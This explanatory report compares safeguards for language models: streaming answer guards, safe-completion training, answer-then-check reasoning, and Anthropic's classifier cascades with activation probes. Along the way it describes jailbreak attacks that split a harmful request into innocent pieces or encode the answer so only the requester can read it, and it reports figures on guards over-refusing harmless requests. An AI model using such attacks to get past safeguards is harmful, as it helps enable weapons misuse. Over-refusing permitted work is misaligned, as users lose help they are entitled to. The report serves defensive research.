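The scores add up to 6, so v = 6/16 = 0.375. This is below StreamGuard's default threshold of 0.5, so a guard that had learned v would let the answer continue. If the next words are "the following message, which you can copy:" and 14 new continuations score 0.95 while two score 0.15, v rises to 0.85, and the guard should flag the prefix.

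Boundary detection would treat the second prefix differently. Fourteen of 16 continuations is 87.5%, enough to make the prefix a candidate, but it contains no phishing message yet. A judge reading only those words would probably call them safe, so the boundary would fall later, inside the message. Both methods use sampled continuations to make their labels, but boundary detection also requires harm in the text already written.

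The sampling happens only during training. In use, StreamGuard reads the request and the prefix and produces a score directly. For the last token of each training answer, the target is the answer's label. The researchers reject a simpler scheme that would give every prefix the finished answer's label, because it would mark openings such as "The" as unsafe whenever they began a harmful answer.

Forecasts are also easier to reuse across model families than boundaries. Each family divides text into tokens differently, so a boundary at a particular token in one may have no exact equivalent in another. StreamGuard's training targets are attached to stretches of text, which avoids this problem. A one-billion-parameter guard built on Google's Gemma 3 and trained on targets prepared for Llama missed only 3.5% of harmful answers in the timing test described below.

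### How the two designs compare

Kavumba and colleagues tested both designs on the 813 answers that Zhao and colleagues annotated, applying the rule of two consecutive flags to both. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence. They averaged F1 over six other test sets. Both Qwen3Guard versions in the table were in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe.

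| Measure | StreamGuard 8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | Qwen3Guard 8B, complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped on time | 92.6% | 89.9% | – |
| Stopped late | 2.5% | 2.2% | – |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% | – |
| Answer-level F1 | 81.9 | 80.4 | 83.6 |
| Harmless XSTest answers flagged | 4.5% | 4.6% | – |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. Every answer in this test was harmful, so a guard that flagged everything immediately would have scored perfectly. The last row, however, suggests that StreamGuard did not gain its advantage by flagging more harmless answers.

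"On time" is generous, because a user may already have read most of a harmful sentence by the time it ends. The test also provides little evidence about harm that emerges late, because the marked sentence came first in 91% of the answers.

The results don't isolate the effect of forecasting, because StreamGuard 8B uses a Llama model, Qwen3Guard-Stream uses a Qwen model, and their training data differ. A fairer test would train the same model on the same answers with each kind of label. The comparison does show that a guard can match a strong boundary detector without any boundary labels.

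Both streaming guards were less accurate than the version that reads complete answers, StreamGuard by 1.7 points and Qwen3Guard-Stream by 3.2. Zhao and colleagues put the average loss for their guard at around two points, and warn that it may be larger for ambiguous phrases early in an answer or for unfamiliar kinds of text. These losses are much smaller than the 14 points that Li and colleagues' largest ordinary guard lost on prefixes. Training on unfinished text seems to prevent most of the accuracy loss from judging early.

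### Forecasting and early commitment

A guard that stops an answer before it contains anything harmful predicts harm, just as a pre-generation check does. It could therefore refuse too early, which is the problem streaming was supposed to solve, and this could happen at any token.

The guard can update its forecast as the answer develops, which a pre-generation check cannot do. In the phishing example, the estimate would have fallen if the prefix had continued with "a false sense of urgency, which readers can learn to spot". The guard can keep revising a low score until the answer ends, but a high score stops the answer, so the model never writes the text that might have corrected it.

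If the forecasts were exact, repeated checking would stop only a limited share of harmless answers. Suppose 2% of the answers to some request turn out harmful. The forecast starts at 0.02 and changes with each token, but its average change is zero. Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, then limits the share of answers in which the forecast ever reaches a threshold τ to at most 0.02/τ, however many times the guard checks. With τ at 0.5, the guard would stop no more than 4% of answers, and at most half of those would have been harmless. With τ at 0.8, it would stop no more than 2.5%, and at most a fifth of those would have been harmless, but it would often take longer to stop the harmful ones.

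Real forecasts are less reliable. StreamGuard's targets describe what four particular models would write, and the model it protects may be more or less cautious than those. When Kavumba and colleagues took all the continuations from Llama 3 8B, the guard stopped 93.8% of harmful answers on time, compared with 85.9% when they took them all from Qwen2.5 7B. Using the highest of the 16 scores instead of the mean raised on-time stops to 95.1%, but it also raised the share of harmless XSTest answers flagged from 4.5% to 6.8% and lowered answer-level F1 to 79.0. Using the highest score treats the worst plausible continuation as the likely one, which is a strong form of early commitment, and these results are a good reason to avoid it.

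Forecasting the rest of an answer can also keep a guard from blocking it too early. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, describe a guard that might block an answer at the word "overdose" even though the answer is about preventing one. In their system, when the guard flags an answer, a second check predicts a summary of the rest and reasons about whether the answer is safe. The system blocks the answer only if both checks find it unsafe. With GPT-4o as the protected model, the second check reduced average over-refusal on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests from 28.71% to 7.20%. The guard in this test had only 0.6 billion parameters, and using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream instead, without a second check, reduced over-refusal to 11.41%. The second check also can't catch anything the first one misses, because it runs only after a flag.

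Yu and colleagues' guard, SentGuard, checks the answer after each sentence instead of each token, on the grounds that part of a sentence often means too little to judge. The system withholds each sentence until the guard clears it, which adds a short delay. Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. On one of those sets, Safe-RLHF, it flagged 15.2% of safe answers, so waiting for the end of a sentence doesn't reliably prevent premature stops.

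Stopping an answer by mistake also does less harm if the model can try again, because the user may still get an answer. Zhao and colleagues connected Qwen3Guard-Stream to CARE, a system that responds to a flag by deleting recent text and steering the model towards a safer continuation, up to five times. They tested it with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a set of mostly harmful requests. With the model's reasoning switched off, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and a larger model also rated the answers higher in quality.

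The evidence for forecasting is weakest for harmless requests whose answers turn harmful. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe requests, because every unsafe answer in their training data came from an unsafe request. StreamGuard therefore had no training examples like the pesticide answer in *HaloGuard 2.0*. In FineHarm, only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers came from harmless requests. Streaming checks could help most in these cases, because the request gives no warning, but their training data contain few or no such examples.

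## The case for judging the answer and not the request

When a harmless request leads to a harmful answer, a check made before the answer is written fails. Such cases are no harder than others for a check on the finished answer, which can find the recipe in the pesticide answer even if the request showed no sign of harm.

Supporters of judging answers object to sorting requests into safe and unsafe at all, because the same dual-use request can lead to a harmless overview or a dangerous procedure. The operator usually can't verify who is asking or why, but it can examine an answer before sending it and estimate how much that answer would help someone who meant harm. Disguising a request also helps an attacker less, because however the request is worded, a useful answer still has to contain the harmful information in some form.

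An operator can apply this view by checking each completed answer and blocking or rewriting those that fail. Checking completed answers is slightly more accurate than checking partial ones. A developer can also reward the model during training for answers that would pass such a check. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 in August 2025.

### One question in two wordings

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two prompts about fireworks. Both ask for the same technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other opens by asking how to do it. OpenAI had trained o3, an earlier reasoning model, either to comply or to refuse. The model answered the first prompt with calculations and a list of components, and refused the second in one sentence. In its chain of thought, it treated the first as a design problem and the second as a request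 for help with an explosive or incendiary device.

Anyone who was refused could have got the full answer by rewording the question, and a technician who happened to use the second wording would have got nothing. The company picked this pair to make a point, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

GPT-5 withheld the figures even when given the first wording. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit model with symbols in place of numbers. This is closer to a polite refusal than a partial answer, and a professional might already know most of this material, so the gain in this example is mainly in safety.

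### How safe-completion training works

The method builds on deliberative alignment, the training that taught o1 to reason about safety rules. In the first stage of that training, the instructions had told the model to choose between complying and refusing. OpenAI replaced that choice with three response modes:

- A direct answer, when the request is harmless.
- A safe-completion, which stays general and leaves out operational detail, when the rules restrict the content but don't ban it outright.
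- A refusal with redirection, which briefly explains the refusal and suggests alternatives, when the model can't safely help even in part.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Grading models read the request and the final answer, but not the chain of thought, and give the answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, each between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer that fully respects the rules has an s of 1, a severe violation has an s of 0, and minor violations fall in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's wider goals and well-being through good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. For a dual-use request, the scores might look like this (all of them invented):

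| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| General explanation with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The general explanation scores highest, so training pushes the model towards it. A reward for correct refusals would give the model no reason to prefer a helpful refusal to a bare one. Multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) also works better here than adding them. If the reward were h + s, an answer with full technical detail would score 1.0, nearly as much as a bare refusal at 1.1.

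A weakness of the product is that the answer with one risky detail scores higher in the table than a refusal with alternatives. If the rules prohibited even a general explanation, a model choosing between these two would get a higher reward by breaking the rules slightly. OpenAI describes the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly respecting the safety rules, but this reward heavily penalises only violations that score close to zero.

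The company also changed the rules. Its earlier policy on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse any request that sought advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled one that did. Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods. Some of the gain in helpfulness may therefore come from the more permissive rules rather than the new reward.

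### What the experiments found

OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and differed only in safety training, so they give better evidence of the method's effects. The models in the production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. An automatic grader labelled every prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, marked each answer as safe or unsafe under the company's policy, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and barely changed the safety of answers to other prompts. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage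 points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a reply that offers only safety information scores 2, and a reply with useful alternatives scores 3, so a model can gain a point on malicious prompts just by explaining its refusals.

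On malicious requests in the illicit category, however, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. The category covers two-thirds of all the prompts, including most of those about crime, weapons and hacking. OpenAI thinks the extra failures are probably of low severity, and multiplying the two scores would allow failures of that kind. A critic would also expect the model to be less safe here, because openly malicious requests are the easiest to refuse on sight.

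The evidence on severity is more favourable. A second grader, which did not see the policy, rated how much harm each unsafe answer could do. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were rated as high or moderate harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so it did not lower its share just by adding trivial violations. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

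An automatic grader that applies the developer's policy may favour a model trained on that policy. To get a more independent view, OpenAI had three to five people compare the models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them the policy.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
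| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| Production pair: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| Production pair: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair. Reviewers without specialist training may overlook a dangerous detail in a technical answer, so these ratings are better evidence about helpfulness than about the most serious risks.

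OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a more mixed picture of gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5. It was significantly safer than GPT-4o on violent and nonviolent illicit requests, which OpenAI credits to safe-completions. It was significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although staff who reviewed the sexually exploitative content found the violations minor. OpenAI doesn't attribute these declines to the new method, but the pattern would make sense if the method helps most where harm depends on detail. A writer can describe a crime in general terms without enabling it, whereas a threat is harmful even when it's vague.

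### Drafting an answer before deciding

Safe-completion training judges finished answers only while the model is learning. When a user later sends a request, the model has to plan an answer before there is one to judge. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 concluded in its chain of thought, before beginning the reply, that it should withhold the figures. Training changed the decision from whether to answer to how much to reveal, but the model still makes that decision early. The method does not check whether the answer follows the plan.

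*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the model judge a summary of its answer, using a method called answer-then-check. The model first summarizes, in one to five sentences, the answer it would naturally give, even if the request is harmful. It then compares the summary with safety rules and writes either a full answer or a refusal, which is the only part the user sees. The researchers reason that a disguise can hide the purpose of a request from the model, but the purpose often becomes obvious once the model starts to answer.

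The dataset for training models this way has about 80,000 examples. An uncensored model wrote the answers to harmful requests, since ordinary models would have refused, and another model summarized the answers. The test used Llama 3.1 8B and harmful requests from StrongREJECT, both in plain form and in seven sets of disguised versions. The table shows each system's average safety, as scored by a classifier not used in training, and the share of harmless XSTest requests that the system answered.

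| System | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.3% | 93.6% |
| Original model with a guard on finished answers | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Answer-then-check | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Answer-then-check with reinforcement learning | 99.6% | 99.2% |

The second row suggests that a disguised request can still get past a check on the finished answer. The guard was Llama Guard 3, which the researchers also used as one of their judges. As a judge, it rated only 78.1% of the guarded system's answers safe, although it had already screened them as the guard. This is probably because the guard read each answer alongside the disguised request, while the judge read it alongside the plain one. Cao and colleagues say that such guards remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts. A guard that reads the whole exchange can recover context that the answer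 lacks, but the request can also mislead it.

The researchers also built their own version of deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons about the rules without first summarising an answer. On two sets of disguised requests, its responses were safe 90.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for answer-then-check before reinforcement learning. Drafting seems to help, but most of the protection probably comes from learning to reason about the rules. The training also slightly lowered average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge, by about two to four points.

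The method can also produce safe-completions. A flat refusal may hurt people who mention self-harm, so Cao and colleagues added about 500 training examples with supportive replies. On 153 test requests, language models acting as judges preferred the trained models' replies to those of the guarded original models in 70% to 83% of comparisons.

Because the extra steps slow the model down, the researchers also trained an adaptive version that skips them for ordinary questions. This brings back the judgement of the request that drafting was supposed to replace, since the model has to decide from the request alone which questions need a check. A harmful request disguised as an ordinary one might avoid the check entirely. In the researchers' tests, though, the adaptive version was about as safe as the full one.

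The second refinement addresses the drafts, which can contain harmful text that the provider must hide. During reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded the model for safe drafts as well as safe final answers, and the drafts became much safer. But the model writes each draft after seeing only the request, so if its draft for a harmful request is safe, it has adjusted to the request before the check begins. That leaves few harmful drafts for the check to find. The most successful version of answer-then-check may therefore work partly because the model got better at recognizing harmful requests early.

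### Refusals that offer an alternative

A system can give constructive replies without judging the answer. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's activations as it writes, without retraining the model, a technique called activation steering. They found that earlier steering methods often produced stock refusals with no explanation or alternative.

Their system first measures how closely the activations at the end of the request align with a direction associated with refusing. If the average alignment across the model's layers is positive, the system steers the answer. Otherwise it leaves the model alone. Steering uses two directions. The researchers derive the refusal direction, v_ref, from the difference between the model's activations on harmful requests it refuses and on harmful requests it answers. The alternative direction, v_alt, comes from the difference between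 explained refusals and bare ones, after removing any overlap with v_ref. At token i of an answer that can be at most T tokens long, the activations h become

h′ = h + a(1 − √(i/T)) × v_ref + b(1 + √(i/T)) × v_alt,

where a and b are the starting strengths. With T at 400, the push towards refusing has halved by token 100 and the push towards alternatives has grown by half. The reply therefore opens as a refusal and turns into an explanation or a safer suggestion.

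In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Kwon and colleagues report more constructive safe replies to harmful requests and little loss of usefulness on harmless ones. The improvement was greatest for models that otherwise gave short refusals. Unlike a bare refusal, an alternative can itself be harmful, so they also measure leakage, which is how often replies that offer an alternative are unsafe.

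This weakens one argument against deciding early. The system chooses whether to intervene before the first token, but a user it wrongly refuses may still receive something useful. However, like a probe trained on the model's behaviour, it doesn't help with harmful requests the model fails to recognise.

### How much judgement of the request remains

OpenAI's policy still considers the request as well as the answer. If a user states a clear intention to do harm, such as wanting to blow up a building, OpenAI instructs the model to refuse, even if the information is general enough that the policy would otherwise allow it. This is sensible, since the same information is more likely to cause harm when the user has announced a plan. But it means the model can't decide from the content of the answer alone, and an attacker can avoid the rule by not mentioning the plan.

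The company still uses the method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives "safe completion rate" as the main measure in its tests of difficult conversations. The measure counts responses and actions that the policy doesn't prohibit, so a flat refusal can pass, and the company tests separately for over-refusal. Across its general tests, it reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. The results for biology show a trade-off:

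| Biology requests | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe responses | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use | Safe responses | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign | Not over-refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Refusals now depend more explicitly on who is asking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter boundary for accounts the company considers higher-risk, which rules out most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that the standard policy permits. The model may therefore refuse one person an answer that it would give to another who asked the same question.

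The company's account of cybersecurity threats suggests why judging answers one at a time isn't enough. A user can combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions or accounts, into a harmful operation, so every answer could pass even a perfect check of finished answers. Detecting the operation requires information about the user and the earlier conversations, most of which is available before the next answer begins.

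Training one model to write safe answers also does not guarantee that the next version will write them. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes independent biological-risk tests of several configurations of a newer OpenAI model. An early version with the separate biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The configurations with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the other safeguards compensated for the failure in the model's training.

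## The case for several checks in sequence

Most of the checks described so far refuse or block as soon as they flag something. In a cascade, a flag instead triggers a slower, more accurate check. The first check can then raise many false alarms without causing many refusals.

Suppose a check that uses little compute flags 99% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones (invented figures). If the system refused every flagged exchange, it would refuse one harmless request in 20. Now suppose a second check examines only the flagged exchanges, and confirms 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Together, the two checks stop 0.99 × 0.95 = 94% of harmful exchanges and refuse 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% of harmless ones. The second check can be a large model because it runs on only about one exchange in 20.

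The same multiplication shows the weakness of a cascade. Harm that the first check misses never reaches the second, so the operator has to set the first check's threshold low. The second check's task is also harder than its 1% error rate suggests, because the first check passes on the harmless exchanges that look most like harmful ones.

### Separate guards for requests and answers

Anthropic's first large system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), had two guards but no escalation. One guard checked the request, the other checked the answer as the model wrote it, and either could block the exchange. The constitution in the title is a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers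 of both kinds to train the guards. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the list and generate more examples.

The answer guard couldn't read the request, so an answer in code might look harmless to it. The researchers therefore trained the request guard to block attempts to set up such a code.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most requests in a given field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success exploited a software fault that released up to 128 tokens after the answer guard had flagged the answer. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable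 as a product.

A revised version, with smaller guards and many more examples of harmless content, raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, the share of successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts to measure how much each guard contributed. About 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the request guard added, and 0.5% with both guards. The request guard stopped most of the prompts that got past safety training, and the answer guard stopped about three-quarters of the rest.

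### Reading the answer together with the request

Further testing exposed a gap between the two guards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Other attacks made the model disguise its answer so that only someone who had read the request could understand it. These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that damage the answer less.

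The researchers replaced both guards with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request before the model starts writing, then checks the answer together with the request after each new batch of tokens. It can therefore refuse at the outset or stop an answer to a request it initially allowed. This helps when a harmful request is split into scattered pieces and looks harmless at first, because it often becomes recognisable once the model starts putting the pieces together. The exchange classifier needed no special training, because the existing request guard did the job well when given the answer too.

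In a new bounty programme with eight questions, the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the separate guards and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate. These counts are so small that, if both systems had been equally easy to break and every query independent, chance alone would have produced a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time.

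One of the two successful attacks got all eight questions answered, so disguise can still fool a guard that reads the request with the answer. Cao and colleagues' results with Llama Guard also suggest this. The tester reportedly took 100 hours to find that attack, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four equivalent attacks on the separate guards.

### Escalating instead of refusing

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the separate guards because a larger model read every answer. Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost with a cascade. A small exchange classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a second classifier, which was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, was roughly three times the size, and made the final decision.

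If running the larger classifier on an exchange costs 1, the average cost of the cascade is about

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

The small classifier accounts for 77% of this, so shrinking the larger one would save little. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but the cascade itself only cut compute about twofold, while newer models and more efficient software cut it threefold. Testers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as before.

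The obvious next step was to make the first stage nearly free, and the researchers did this with a linear probe, which reuses the protected model's activations. For a model with L layers and d activations per layer, this takes about 2Ld operations per token. A separate guard with N parameters takes about 2N. Cunningham and colleagues compare a probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which they take to have 46 layers of 4,096 activations, with a guard built on the 4-billion-parameter version:

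- Probe: 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token
- Small guard: 2 × 4,000,000,000 = 8 billion operations per token

The guard needs about 21,000 times as much computation as a probe, so with a probe as the first stage, almost all the remaining computation goes to the exchanges it escalates. In the final system these make up about 5.5% of traffic, so the average computation per exchange falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers report.

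### Teaching a probe to wait for the harm

A probe that runs throughout the answer has to raise an alarm at the right point, but its training labels apply only to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same question and the same three sentences about how nerve agents affect the body. Exchange A then explains how to make a nerve agent and is labeled 1 (harmful), while exchange B explains how hospitals treat people exposed to one and is labeled 0.

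Until A and B diverge, their text and activations are identical, so the probe must give them the same score. If p is the probability of harm it assigns at a token, a standard training loss adds −log p for that token in A and −log(1 − p) in B. The total is lowest when p is 0.5, so training would teach the probe to assign a 50% probability of harm to a harmless opening.

A score of 0.5 might be right for a forecasting guard such as StreamGuard, since half of these continuations are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues regard that score as a mistake. Stopping at the opening would deprive B's reader of the medical information and gain little in A, because the probe can still stop that answer when the dangerous part begins.

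Their solution is to give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. If z_t is its score at token t, with positive scores indicating harm, the loss for an exchange with label y is

L = Σ w_t × BCE(y, p_t), where p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)) and w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z_s/τ).

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the standard loss described above, which is −log p_t if y is 1 and −log(1 − p_t) if y is 0. The constant τ controls how much more weight high scores get, and the researchers set it to 1. The table applies the formula to invented scores at four points in each exchange. The first two points are in the shared opening, and the probe is wrong at the end of B.

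| Exchange | Scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which turns harmful | −3, −3, 2, 3 | 1.57 | 0.08 |
| B, which stays harmless | −3, −3, −3, 2 | 0.57 | 2.09 |

Equal weights penalize the probe heavily in A for correctly treating the opening as harmless. The new weights give the opening only 0.4% of the total, so that penalty almost disappears. They also penalize the false alarm in B much more, which is appropriate because a single alarm can end the whole answer when the probe is in use.

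The probe can't avoid the loss by scoring everything low. If every score in A were −3, the weights would be equal and the loss would be about 3. The probe has to raise its score somewhere in A, and raising it in the opening would increase the loss on B, so training pushes it to raise its score on the harmful passage.

Sharma and colleagues trained the first-generation answer guard to predict the label of the whole answer from every prefix, then gradually shifted the training towards the highest score so far. When Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe this way, it let more attacks through than it did when trained with the new loss.

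### Smoothing the scores

A probe may give an isolated word a high score for no good reason. During training, the researchers therefore replace each score with the average of the last M:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M.

The averaged score z̄_t then replaces z_t in the loss. They found that M = 16 worked well and that much longer or shorter windows did worse. If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 8, the average is about −2.3, well below the level that would raise an alarm. The drawback is a short delay, because if the scores jump from −3 to 3 when the harm begins, the average doesn't rise above zero until the ninth harmful token. In use, the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, so it stores only one number.

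The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with each classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe beat the small classifier from the first cascade and came close to the one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used every layer of the model, and it did worse with fewer layers. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason to have it trigger a second check instead of refusing by itself.

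### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the larger classifier doesn't simply overrule the probe. For an escalated exchange, the system calculates

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose the probe's score is 3 and the system blocks any exchange with a combined score above zero (both figures are invented). If the classifier scores the exchange −4, the combined score is −0.15 and the answer continues. If the classifier scores it −2, the combined score is 0.75 and the system blocks the exchange, even though the classifier alone would have let it pass.

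Averaging helps because the two make different mistakes. Their rankings of attacks agreed less than those of two separate guards, perhaps because the probe uses the protected model's activations while the guards use only text. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair of classifiers on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which somewhat favours the combinations. However, equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

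The table compares the four systems. The first is Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate differs from the one Sharma and colleagues reported.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer guards | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 |
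| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 |

The final system clearly needs less compute, but the gain in security is less certain. Testers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries to it, but by the same calculation as before, a result at least this favourable compared with the separate guards would occur about 15% of the time by chance if the two were equally secure. The bounties, some of the questions and the protected models also changed between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, and the paper reports no equivalent attempt on the final system.

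The final system also refuses more than the two before it. It refused 0.05% of all production queries during a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper doesn't report how many of the refused queries were harmless, so it isn't a measured false positive rate. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05% overall, but it could be much higher for a few users. Sharma and colleagues found that their guards' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, which chemists ask far more often than most people do.

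Still, these figures strongly support escalation. The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of the flagged exchanges went ahead. The probe also runs on every exchange while the model is writing, whether or not the request looks suspicious. A cascade that inspected answers only after flagging the request would miss the pesticide answer in *HaloGuard 2.0*.

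### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's cascade begins with a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two areas where the company has extra safeguards. If it does, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard compares the answer with a detailed list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI used this design for biology in 2025 and applies it in both areas for GPT-6 Astra.

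The cascade makes this slow model practical by sending it only a small share of conversations. The topic filter can harmlessly escalate a student's virology homework, provided the reasoning model clears it. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this filter with their own first stage, which looks for attempts to get past the safeguards. Recognising a topic is probably easier than recognising an attack, but a topic filter has to escalate a lot of legitimate science, and an attacker could try to disguise a biology question.

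For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations. If they detect signs that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The answer then resumes or stops for good. A forecast can therefore interrupt an answer without ending it, which avoids the main danger of forecasting described earlier.

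In an outside test of Astra's safeguards, SecureBio found that the system refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its answers to the others it should have refused can vary greatly in how dangerous they are. The system also answered fewer of the benign requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. Four private companies that tried to break the safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

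Suspicion raised by one request can also affect how later ones are checked. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, if a user seems to be breaking the company's rules, it may withhold streamed answers until extra checks have finished. An answer starts to appear only if it passes. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules.

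### Sending the request to a weaker model

A second check reduces the number of false alarms, and Anthropic's substitute models make each one less disruptive. When Anthropic's filters block a request to Claude Fable, which has advanced skills in hacking and biology, the request goes to a substitute chosen by subject. Claude Opus 5 receives requests about biology and chemistry, along with some about building advanced AI models, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 receives those about offensive hacking techniques. The reasoning is that a question may be too risky for the most capable model to answer but acceptable for a less capable one.

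This allows the company to set very broad filters. They catch a large fraction of the biology questions that Anthropic considers dual-use, including questions about drug design, and the company advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable for now. It also warns people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect frequent switches. Such filters would be hard to defend if every flag led to a refusal. A student with a simple question may lose almost nothing when the model switches, but a researcher who needs the stronger model does not get it.

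One flag can also affect later messages. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the filter again. For developers who have set up automatic substitution, Anthropic remembers the switch for about an hour and tries to send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute. This avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail, but it applies an early judgement to messages the user hasn't written yet. The filters also check files, search results and other material the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch.

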